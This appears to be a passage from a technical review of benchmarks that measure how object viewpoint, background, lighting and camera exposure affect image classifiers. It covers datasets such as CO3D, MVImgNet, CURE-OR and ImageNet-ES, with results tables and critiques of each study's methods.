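For *Common Objects in 3D* (CO3D), Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to place an object on a solid surface and film it while moving in a full circle around it. For *MVImgNet*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had about 1,000 people film objects in their daily lives. Each video lasts about 10 seconds, and the object has to take up more than 15% of the picture. The *Supplement for MVImgNet* (2023) explains that people left objects where they found them, so a sofa against a wall isn't filmed from behind.

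| | CO3D | MVImgNet |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | Nearly 19,000 | 219,188 |
| Frames | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Categories | 50 | 238, of which 65 are also in ImageNet |
| Frames per video | About 80 | About 30 |
| Usual coverage | 360° | 180° |
| Source of the object masks | PointRend, a segmentation network | CarveKit, a background-removal program |

Both datasets have larger successors. Yu and colleagues released MVImgNet2.0 in February 2025, bringing the total to about 520,000 objects in 515 categories. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (Liu, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) introduced uCO3D, which covers more than 1,000 categories and in which every video goes all the way around its object.

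### Recovering the camera's position

Neither team measured where the phone was. They calculated it from the frames with COLMAP, a program for structure from motion, which works in three steps:

1. Find small, distinctive details in each frame, such as the corner of a rug.
2. Match the details that appear in several frames.
3. Adjust the estimated camera positions and the 3D positions of the details until each detail falls on the right pixel in every frame.

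Reizenstein and colleagues note that camera tracking usually relies on the background. They discarded 18% of their videos because the estimated camera positions were inaccurate. Yu and colleagues kept about 219,000 of their 260,000 videos. A bare wall has few details to match, so the discarded videos probably included many with plain surroundings. The collections may therefore have too few of the clean backgrounds common in rendered sweeps.

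COLMAP describes the direction in which each camera points with a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the matrices for two frames, the rotation between them is *R*₂ multiplied by the inverse of *R*₁. Its angle is:

θ = arccos [ (trace − 1) ÷ 2 ]

The trace is the sum of the three numbers on the matrix's diagonal. Suppose someone walks 30° around a chair and holds the phone level. The diagonal is then 0.866, 1 and 0.866, so the trace is 2.732 and the angle is arccos(0.866), or 30°.

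The formula also counts rotations of the phone that don't reveal a new side of the object. If the person tilts the phone sideways by 20° during the same walk, the diagonal becomes 0.814, 0.940 and 0.866, and the formula gives 36°. A researcher can avoid this error by drawing a line from the chair to each camera position and measuring the angle between the two lines.

Neither calculation identifies the front of the chair. An angle of 0° usually means the first frame of the video, which could show any side. To measure a loss from the canonical pose, someone has to label a frontal frame for each object. In *MVGBench*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 332 objects from the two collections to test programs that generate new views of an object.

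### Outlining objects from unseen angles

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025), Lilova, Bibo and colleagues used MVImgNet to measure how performance changes with angle. They sorted frames into seven bins, centred at 15° intervals from 0° to 90° from the first frame, and kept the frame closest to the centre of each bin. The 15 categories included sofas, toilets, toy cats and broccoli. The number of images per bin ranged from 23 for beds to 783 for toy cats.

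The task was to outline the object rather than name it from the whole image. The researchers used a pretrained network, without changing it, to convert each small patch of an image into a list of features. They stored patches from some angles in a memory, each with a label such as "toy cat" or "background". Each patch of a new image took its label from the 30 most similar patches in the memory. The score was the overlap between the predicted and correct areas divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the 15 categories and the background.

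The harder versions of the task stored fewer angles. The easy version stored 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° and tested the angles in between. The extreme version stored only 0° and tested all the others.

| Network | Easy | Extreme | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
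| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

In the extreme version, scores fell fastest at small angles and then levelled off. Lilova and colleagues defined a breaking point as a fall of at least 10% of the 0° score from one bin to the next. Only TIPS had one, a fall of 11.5% between 15° and 30°. The largest fall between bins was 9.7% for C-RADIOv2 and no more than 5.6% for any other network. The scores of DINO and SigLIP 2 recovered slightly at 90°.

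A larger memory helped less when it contained only one angle. Roughly tripling the number of stored patches raised the average score by 0.043 in the easy version and 0.025 in the extreme, single-angle version. Similarly, in the held-out combinations, adding images helped less than adding viewpoints.

The test is also closer to those experiments than to a sweep of a finished classifier, because it restricts the examples a network can use. The memory seems to contain the same objects as the test images, filmed in the same rooms, so a network may only need to match a toy cat to other images of the same toy. This would make the losses smaller than they would be for unfamiliar objects.

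The results also can't replace a test of how well the networks name objects, because a network can recognize an object from a new side without producing similar features for each patch. SigLIP 2 lost about three times as much as DINOv2 here, in relative terms. But in the ObjectNet tests, with larger versions of the two networks, SigLIP 2 lost about half as many points as DINOv2.

### Training on several views of each object

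Yu and colleagues tested what they call view consistency. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone and others on ImageNet mixed with MVImgNet frames, then tested them all on new MVImgNet images. They reported each network's accuracy and the variance of its confidence across viewpoints, where low variance should indicate consistency.

| Added to ImageNet | Accuracy | Variance of confidence |
|---|---|---|
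| Nothing | 53.09% | 0.207 |
| One frame per video and four altered copies of it | 71.48% | 0.105 |
| Five frames per video, far apart | 77.23% | 0.103 |
| Five consecutive frames per video | 77.31% | 0.102 |

Most of the benefit came from training on MVImgNet's objects and settings, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the multi-view images make recognition more consistent. A single frame per video, with changes such as rotation and recolouring, brought 18 of the 24 points of improvement and almost all of the fall in variance. The real extra views added about 6 points.

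It is also odd that frames far apart did no better than consecutive ones. If a video covers 180° in 30 frames, five consecutive frames span only about 24°. Perhaps small changes of view are enough, as they were for Sanyal and colleagues' network on Toybox. But different videos also start from different sides of their objects, so consecutive frames from many videos could together show a category from every side.

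The variance is hard to interpret as a measure of sensitivity because Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated it within each video or across all images. If they calculated it across all images, it would include differences between easy and hard objects. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and a variance of 0.207 within each video would mean that confidence in nearly every object swings between near 0 and near 1.

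They also trained a network on a mixture of CO3D and ImageNet and compared the two mixtures:

| Trained with | Accuracy on CO3D | Accuracy on MVImgNet |
|---|---|---|
| CO3D frames | 91.25% | 57.93% |
| MVImgNet frames | 84.83% | 77.31% |

Yu and colleagues take the smaller drop from training on MVImgNet as evidence of greater robustness to viewpoint. A simpler explanation is that MVImgNet has almost five times as many categories, so it prepares a network better for CO3D than CO3D does for MVImgNet. The table is more useful as a warning about comparisons between datasets, because scores fell by 6 to 19 points when a network was trained on one collection and tested on the other, even though both consist of walk-around videos of everyday objects.

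### Searching for the viewpoints that cause errors

A classifier's average accuracy over a walk around an object can hide a few viewpoints from which it always fails. *ViewFool*, by Dong and colleagues (2022), searches for such viewpoints. It uses photographs of a real object to train a neural radiance field, a small network that predicts the colour and density at each point in space. The trained network can render the object from viewpoints that nobody photographed, so the search can include those too.

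*ViewFool* searches for a range of viewpoints that cause errors instead of a single one. This helps with a photographic check because a photographer only has to get close to such a region, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to place a real camera at an exact viewpoint. It also acknowledges that a digital version always differs from the real object. A radiance field is usually least accurate far from the original photographs, and a search for errors may find more of them where the reconstruction is poor. The failures are therefore good candidates to photograph, but they don't show how often a classifier fails on real objects.

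The search produced ImageNet-V, a test set of renders from misleading viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduces a larger version, ImageNet-V+, with 100,000 images, and argues that datasets such as ObjectNet can't measure performance from the worst viewpoints. That is true, but a worst-case score also can't be compared directly with an average over a video.

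Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, tested models on both kinds of image. They set out to make CLIP and similar models less sensitive to viewpoint, using 4.6 million images with captions. The images include renders of 3D models and frames from MVImgNet. The training objective is:

total loss = image–text loss + λ × distance between unusual views and the object's typical view

λ sets the weight of the second part. For each object, the method finds the five views whose features are furthest from a weighted average over all the object's views, then pulls those features towards that average. Focusing on these outliers preserves most of what the model has already learned.

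They evaluated the models on ImageNet-V, ImageNet-V+ and two sets of photographs. One is the part of a dataset called OOD-CV that shows objects in unusual poses. The other is the set of rotated objects that Kanezaki, Matsushita and Nishida (2018) released as *MIRO*. These are the average accuracies of the seven models that they tuned:

| Test set | Kind of image | Before | After | Models that improved |
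|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | Renders, misleading viewpoints | 62% | 68% | 7 of 7 |
| ImageNet-V+ | Renders, misleading viewpoints | 47% | 63% | 7 of 7 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | Photographs | 51% | 56% | 6 of 7 |
| MIRO | Photographs | 37% | 40% | 6 of 7 |

Results on the renders and photographs mostly changed in the same direction, but the gain on ImageNet-V+ was three to five times as large as the gains on photographs. The tuning data included renders from a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects released with ImageNet-V+, so similar objects and graphics may explain part of the difference. The largest MetaCLIP model gained 9 points on ImageNet-V+ but lost about 2 on each set of photographs.

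ImageNet-V+ was a better guide to which models do well. Across the 12 models without this tuning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the MIRO ranking but only 0.56 with the OOD-CV ranking. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs gave correlations of 0.82 and 0.58, so much of the agreement comes from better models doing better on everything.

Ruan and colleagues also tested LLaVA-13b, a model that writes text about images. They counted a caption as correct if its wording was similar enough to the object's label. With a lenient threshold, LLaVA was right on 70.6% of ordinary OOD-CV photographs and 60.8% of those with unusual poses. With the strictest threshold, it was right on 45.4% of ordinary photographs and 48.6% of those with unusual poses. These results therefore don't establish whether unusual poses make LLaVA more or less accurate.

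On synthetic objects, LLaVA scored 60.8% with the lenient threshold, about the same as on the photographs of unusual poses. On ImageNet-V+ it scored only 32.5%. Rendering alone is therefore a poor explanation for the low score, which more likely comes from the deliberate choice of misleading viewpoints.

Newer work on models that handle text and images uses walk-around videos for other abilities. *SpaceVista* (2025) uses around 10,000 videos of small objects from uCO3D in a dataset on spatial reasoning at scales from millimetres to kilometres. A model could do well on questions about sizes and distances and still misname a chair seen from behind, so such a score would not show whether the model is sensitive to viewpoint.

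### Separating the object from the room

Walk-around videos can't test claims about overturned objects because the object stays upright. They also mix the effect of viewpoint with that of the background, which changes as the camera moves. The direction of the light relative to the camera changes too. A vase lit by a window behind the camera may appear as a dark outline once the camera faces the window, and the phone may adjust its exposure.

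The supplied masks make it possible to remove the background. A researcher can replace everything outside the object with grey, then measure the loss again. Here is an invented example:

| | Accuracy from the front | Accuracy at 90° | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Object on grey | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

In this example, masking the background removes 7 of the 18 points. The remaining 11 combine the effects of viewpoint and light, because masking doesn't change the light on the object. Comparing frames with similar brightness would help a little, but it can't remove differences in shadows and reflections.

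Masking the background can also affect accuracy. Abbas and Deny found that a plain grey background made most networks worse at recognizing turned objects. If grey lowers accuracy by the same number of points from every angle, it doesn't affect the measured loss. But if a network relies on the background mainly when the object itself is hard to recognize, grey will lower accuracy more from unusual angles, and the loss measured on the masked images will be too large.

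Faulty outlines are a more serious problem. Lilova and colleagues looked into their low scores for beds and found that some of MVImgNet's masks left out the headboard or included the shadow between two beds. They also saw low scores for thin objects such as coat racks, where a small error in the outline can change the shape considerably.

Errors in the masks may depend on the viewpoint. Yu and colleagues found that U2Net, a network that outlines the main object in a picture, worked well on some views of an object and failed on others. If the program that made the masks has the same weakness, it will cut off more of the object at the angles that are hard for a classifier. The classifier would then seem more sensitive to viewpoint than it is.

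To check, the researcher could correct the masks by hand for a small sample and see whether the loss changes. Enlarging every mask by a few pixels is another option, which would restore missing edges but also bring back a strip of the room. The researcher could also paste all the cut-outs of an object onto the same photograph of an empty room. This would keep a natural background constant, though the shadows would be wrong.

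### How much accuracy ordinary viewpoints cost

Abbas and Deny measured a 5.2% loss on CO3D, which is the most direct evidence about naming objects in these videos. They took 1,000 frames from each of ten categories that are also in ImageNet. For comparison, they used pictures of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet.

Even that small loss may have little to do with viewpoint. The same networks were 10.4% less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, though both mostly show objects in their usual poses. Switching from one set of photographs to another can therefore lower accuracy by twice the difference between ImageNetV2 and CO3D. But many CO3D frames show ordinary views, which reduce the average loss. If a third of the frames caused no loss, the loss on the others would be about 8%.

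The result doesn't contradict the much larger losses on renders, or the 97% error rate that Alcorn and colleagues found, because those tests mostly used poses that nobody would see while walking around an object.

Two other findings from rendered images fit the videos better. Large training sets seem to help, because four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. Shape also seems to matter. In Lilova and colleagues' test, the durian, an almost spherical fruit, was among the easiest categories from new angles, and the coat rack was the hardest. This is consistent with the finding that orientation matters little for balls, although the coat rack may be hard partly because its thin parts are difficult to outline from any angle.

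uCO3D allows a matched comparison of photographs and renders, since it includes both the original video and a 3D reconstruction of each object. A researcher could leave out some frames, build the reconstruction from the rest, and render it from the camera positions of the omitted frames. Each omitted frame and its render would show the same object from the same viewpoint. Masking the background in both and comparing a classifier's accuracy at each angle would show whether the gap in accuracy between photographs and renders grows as the camera moves away from the front.

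## CURE-OR and ImageNet-ES, photographs with set backgrounds, lights and cameras

In a walk-around video, the background and light change with the viewpoint. CURE-OR shows each object in the same orientations in front of several backgrounds, so it can test the finding from rendered images that clutter lowers accuracy. In ImageNet-ES, each picture appears under many camera settings and two kinds of room light. This makes it a good test of exposure, but it can't show how light falls on a solid object because the camera is photographing a screen.

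### The photographs and altered copies in CURE-OR

Temel and colleagues photographed 100 objects, including toys, office supplies and household items. They took pictures of each one from the front, back, left, right and top, using three phones, a webcam and a Nikon single-lens reflex camera. Three of the five backgrounds were in a studio light box: a white sheet and printed pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The other two were a real living room and a real office.

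100 objects × 5 backgrounds × 5 orientations × 5 cameras = 12,500 photographs

CURE-OR has a million images because software made 79 altered copies of each photograph. The copies are darker, brighter, blurred, shrunk, changed in contrast, speckled with random dots or overlaid with dirt patterns. Each type of change comes in four or five strengths, in colour and in grey. An underexposed image is therefore a digitally darkened copy of a normal photograph.

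The team tested two commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision, each on 23 objects that it recognized relatively well. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the service's top five. Accuracy on the colour images, including the altered copies, was 25.78% for Amazon and 5.66% for Microsoft. Microsoft's accuracy on all 100 objects was 1.83%. Blur, random dots and one kind of dirt reduced accuracy the most, and shrinking the image reduced it the least.

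Removing all colour lowered Amazon's score by 3 points, about an eighth of its original score, and Microsoft's by 2 points, over a third of its original.

### Accuracy by background, orientation and camera

The following year, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2019), in *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions*, compared the results by background, orientation and camera. The order was much the same for both services:

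| Factor | Highest accuracy | In between | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | White sheet | Printed kitchen and living room | Real living room and office |
| Orientation | Front | Back, left and right | Top |
| Camera | Nikon and webcam | – | The three phones |

The choice of camera mattered less than background or orientation. The paper gives these accuracies only in graphs, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their sizes. The averages also include the altered copies, so they understate how much background matters in a clear photograph. If heavy blur already makes an object unrecognizable, changing the background can't lower accuracy any further.

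The researchers also measured how much each group of photographs differed from the best condition, a front view on white taken with the Nikon. They used features from VGG, a network that classifies images, and several simpler measures. Across backgrounds, differences in VGG features had a rank correlation of up to 0.94 with accuracy. A simple count of colours reached 0.88 for Amazon and 0.91 for Microsoft. These correlations are the best from many combinations of features and distance measures, so they are probably somewhat too high. They also don't explain the losses in accuracy, since a real office differs from a white sheet in clutter, colour and light.

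### Clutter, misleading context and pasted edges

A background can lower accuracy in at least three ways, which rendered tests easily mix up:

| Effect | Example | Possible in a render or pasted image? | Possible in an unedited photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Books and cables around a mug compete with its outline | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading context | A mug beside a bathroom sink looks like a soap dispenser | Yes | Yes |
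| Seam or lighting mismatch | A mug has a cut-out edge, or its light comes from the wrong side | Yes | No |

Careful rendering can reduce the third effect, but only a photograph of the object in its actual surroundings rules it out. The other two need experimental control whether the images are rendered or photographed.

CURE-OR's printed backdrops are an intermediate case. The object has no cut-out edge, but the studio lamps may light it from a different direction than the light in the printed kitchen. The real rooms have neither problem, and accuracy was lowest there. Bad compositing therefore can't be the only reason that classifiers do worse on busy backgrounds. It could still add to the losses on renders, and a researcher could measure this with photographs:

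seam effect = accuracy in the real room − accuracy when pasted into a photograph of the same room

CURE-OR includes photographs of each object in both rooms and against a white background. The object can be cut out of the white-background photographs, but the researcher would also need photographs of the rooms without the object.

The three studio backdrops provide the best test of clutter because the lamps stay the same. Both services did better on the white sheet than on the printed rooms, a difference in the same direction as 3DB's finding that accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. Temel and colleagues attribute the further drop in the real rooms to complex backgrounds and to the printed ones being out of focus, but the light on the object also changed, so this drop is harder to interpret.

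In 3DB, clutter also seemed to matter more than an unusual setting, because the classifier recognized a mug better outdoors than indoors. CURE-OR's results with white backgrounds seem consistent with this, since an empty white space is an unusual setting for a stapler. However, online shops usually photograph products on white, so white may be a familiar setting for these objects as well as an uncluttered one.

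A better test would compare two kinds of object in the two real rooms:

context effect = (office supplies in the office − office supplies in the living room) − (household items in the office − household items in the living room)

Suppose a service recognizes 40% of the photographs of office supplies in the office and 34% in the living room, while its scores for household items are 31% in the office and 33% in the living room. The context effect is 6 − (−2) = 8 points. If extra clutter in one room lowers both groups' scores by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change. The published analysis doesn't make this comparison, and the result would be very uncertain with only about four objects per category. A current model that recognizes most of the 100 objects would allow a better estimate.

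### Photographing a screen, then prints

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, introduced ImageNet-ES, where "ES" stands for environment and sensor. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. They varied ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening), and also let the camera choose for itself. Half of the pictures form the test set:

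1,000 pictures × 2 lighting conditions × (27 manual settings + 5 automatic shots) = 64,000 photographs

These are the results for four of the networks:

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
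| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 lost only about 6 points on photographs of the screen taken with the best manual setting, so the screen itself is a minor problem and most of the other losses come from the camera settings. Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most networks. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic settings are designed to please people, but a bright screen in a dark room may also be unusually hard to expose correctly.

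Some of the settings are extreme. According to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), ISO ranges from 200 to 12,800 in the validation half of ImageNet-ES, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a set of photographs from Flickr. The average over manual settings is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary photographs cause errors.

A screen also gives off its own light, so the lamps have only a limited effect on the photograph. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with prints on plastic banners and added lighting from only the left or only the right. The new set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of the same 1,000 test pictures. With automatic exposure, 12 networks averaged 34.2% accuracy on the prints and 59.8% on the screen.

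### Digital corruptions and real camera settings

ImageNet-C is the usual test of whether a classifier copes with poor image quality. It applies noise, blur, changes of brightness and other corruptions to finished photographs. Two training methods are known to help on it. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately disturbed network. Baek and colleagues tested whether they also help with real camera settings by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 in several ways:

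| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, cropped and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with AugMix, DeepAugment and simple colour changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by photographs of the screen | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, with all the digital changes | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The digital methods helped with digital corruptions but not with photographed ones. *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern, with a gain of 7 points on ImageNet-C and no change on ImageNet-ES.

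AugMix and DeepAugment may still help with real cameras. In the earlier table of four networks, the ResNet-50 that used both methods scored 11 points higher on the manual settings than the ordinary one. The fine-tuning result may differ because the fine-tuning used only about 1,000 pictures, while the stronger network used the methods in a much longer training run. According to the paper, that network also had a larger pretraining set, which may explain part of its higher score.

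Three methods that adjust a network during testing also gave mixed results. They lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%, but raised it on the prints from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%.

Software can imitate real camera settings much better if it learns from photographs taken with them. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 128 combinations of light and camera settings, using 200 photographs per combination, to give an ordinary picture the look of that combination. Replacing half of a classifier's training images with these imitations raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 54.7%, and using real photographs instead raised it to 55.5%. The gap between imitations and photographs was wider on the prints, where accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0% with imitations and to 17.6% with photographs.

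So the usual digital changes are weak probably because they are the wrong changes, not simply because they are digital. But the experiment measures how useful the imitations are for training. It doesn't show that a classifier makes the same errors on an imitation as on the matching photograph, which a test set requires.

Tests that change brightness digitally are hard to compare with tests that change camera settings. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu et al., 2023), ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% on unaltered pictures to about 80% when they were five steps darker or brighter, and to 71.6% at ten steps brighter. These steps don't correspond to any camera setting. A camera that lets in too much light records bright areas as plain white, losing the detail there. Raising the ISO also adds noise, which brightening a clean picture doesn't reproduce.

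### Exposure and the direction of light

Exposure and the direction of light affect an image differently. For a matt surface, the recorded brightness at each point is roughly:

brightness = exposure × lamp strength × share of light the surface reflects × cosine of the angle at which the light arrives

The angle is 0° when the lamp faces the surface directly. If the lamp becomes twice as strong and the shutter stays open half as long, the picture hardly changes. Moving the lamp, however, can change how bright one face of an object is relative to another. Suppose a lamp shines on a white box at 20° to the front face and 70° to the side. The cosines are 0.94 and 0.34, so the front is 2.7 times as bright as the side. If the lamp moves until the angles are reversed, the side becomes 2.7 times as bright as the front. No exposure setting can make this change, because exposure multiplies the brightness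 of both faces by the same number.

On a screen or a print, both faces of the box lie on one flat surface. A lamp at the side can make one half of the picture brighter, but it can't reverse the shading on the box or move its shadow. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen may miss the interaction between light and solid objects. Printed pictures depend on the lamps, but they have the same limitation.

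The results on the screen are mostly effects of exposure. With automatic exposure, turning the lamps off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the network. With a fixed manual setting, turning them off could change accuracy by as much as 18.2 points. With the best camera settings for each condition, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with the lamps on and 78.5% with them off.

The prints show the same thing under light from different sides. These are the scores of the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment:

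| Lamps | Automatic exposure | One fixed manual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Both at half strength | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| Right lamp only, full strength | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| Left lamp only, half strength | 35.4% | 20.8% |

Scores varied by 28 points with the fixed setting but by no more than 2 with automatic exposure. The first two rows have about the same total lamp setting but a different arrangement of light, and accuracy with automatic exposure was the same for both. This is good evidence that, at least for this network, uneven light on a flat picture matters little once the camera adjusts its exposure, but it isn't evidence about shadows.

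The low accuracy on the prints also has causes unrelated to light. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the pictures again and photographed them at five brightness levels. With automatic exposure, the same 12 model configurations averaged:

| Version of the 20 pictures | Average accuracy |
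|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs | 28.4% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% |

Twenty pictures is a small sample, but changing only the print size and zoom changed accuracy by 34 points. The released photographs were also darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for the whole white page and left the small picture too dark.

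These choices reversed one of the original study's main conclusions. Its method, Lens, takes several photographs and keeps the one with the highest classifier confidence. Lens beat automatic exposure by about 21 points on the released photographs of these 20 pictures, but did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four new versions. Researchers who overlook how a real photograph was taken can be misled as badly as they can by a render.

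### Solid objects under changing light

Some studies have photographed solid objects under different lights, but none is a large test of how light direction affects an already trained classifier. *SenseShift6D* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) contains photographs of six household objects at five brightness levels and many exposure settings. Choosing the ideal camera settings for each scene raised the average score of pretrained models by up to 16.2 points. However, the models estimated each object's position and orientation rather than naming it, and the lamps never moved.

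Yuan and colleagues moved the lamp in a small trial with models of a dog, a frog and two cars. The light was either reflected, in front of the object or behind it, and its strength also differed between these three settings. With automatic exposure, accuracy averaged 62.5% across the three settings, but the researchers didn't report a figure for each one. When they chose the best of 288 exposures for each object, light and network, accuracy rose to 97.9%. Even a backlit object may therefore be recognizable at the right exposure. Some of these successes could be luck, though, because any of 118 labels counted as correct for the dog, and a network had 288 chances to give one of them.

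Two other studies tested how training affects recognition under new lights. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) used photographs of oranges lit by patterns from a projector. It found that training a classifier on renders designed to fool it could improve its accuracy on these photographs, but describes the experiments as preliminary. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) trained networks on photographs of solid toys under one light and tested them on new toys under six.

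The photographs are more useful for checking rendered claims about brightness. Alcorn and colleagues found little difference between bright, medium and dark renders, but accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further. Accuracy on the screen photographs started higher, and it also fell only slightly as long as the camera adjusted its exposure. A renderer with fixed exposure behaves like a camera on a manual setting, so dimming its lamp also underexposes the image. Anyone reporting a rendered sweep should therefore state whether the renderer adjusts its exposure, because the same change of light could lower accuracy by 3 points with adjustment and 18 without it.

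Neither CURE-OR nor ImageNet-ES changes the colour of the lamps, so they can't explain why coloured light did little harm in the renders by Ibrahim and colleagues but gave low scores in *PUG*. iLab-20M, which has photographs of solid toys with one lamp on at a time, is a much larger source on the direction of light than the trial with four models.
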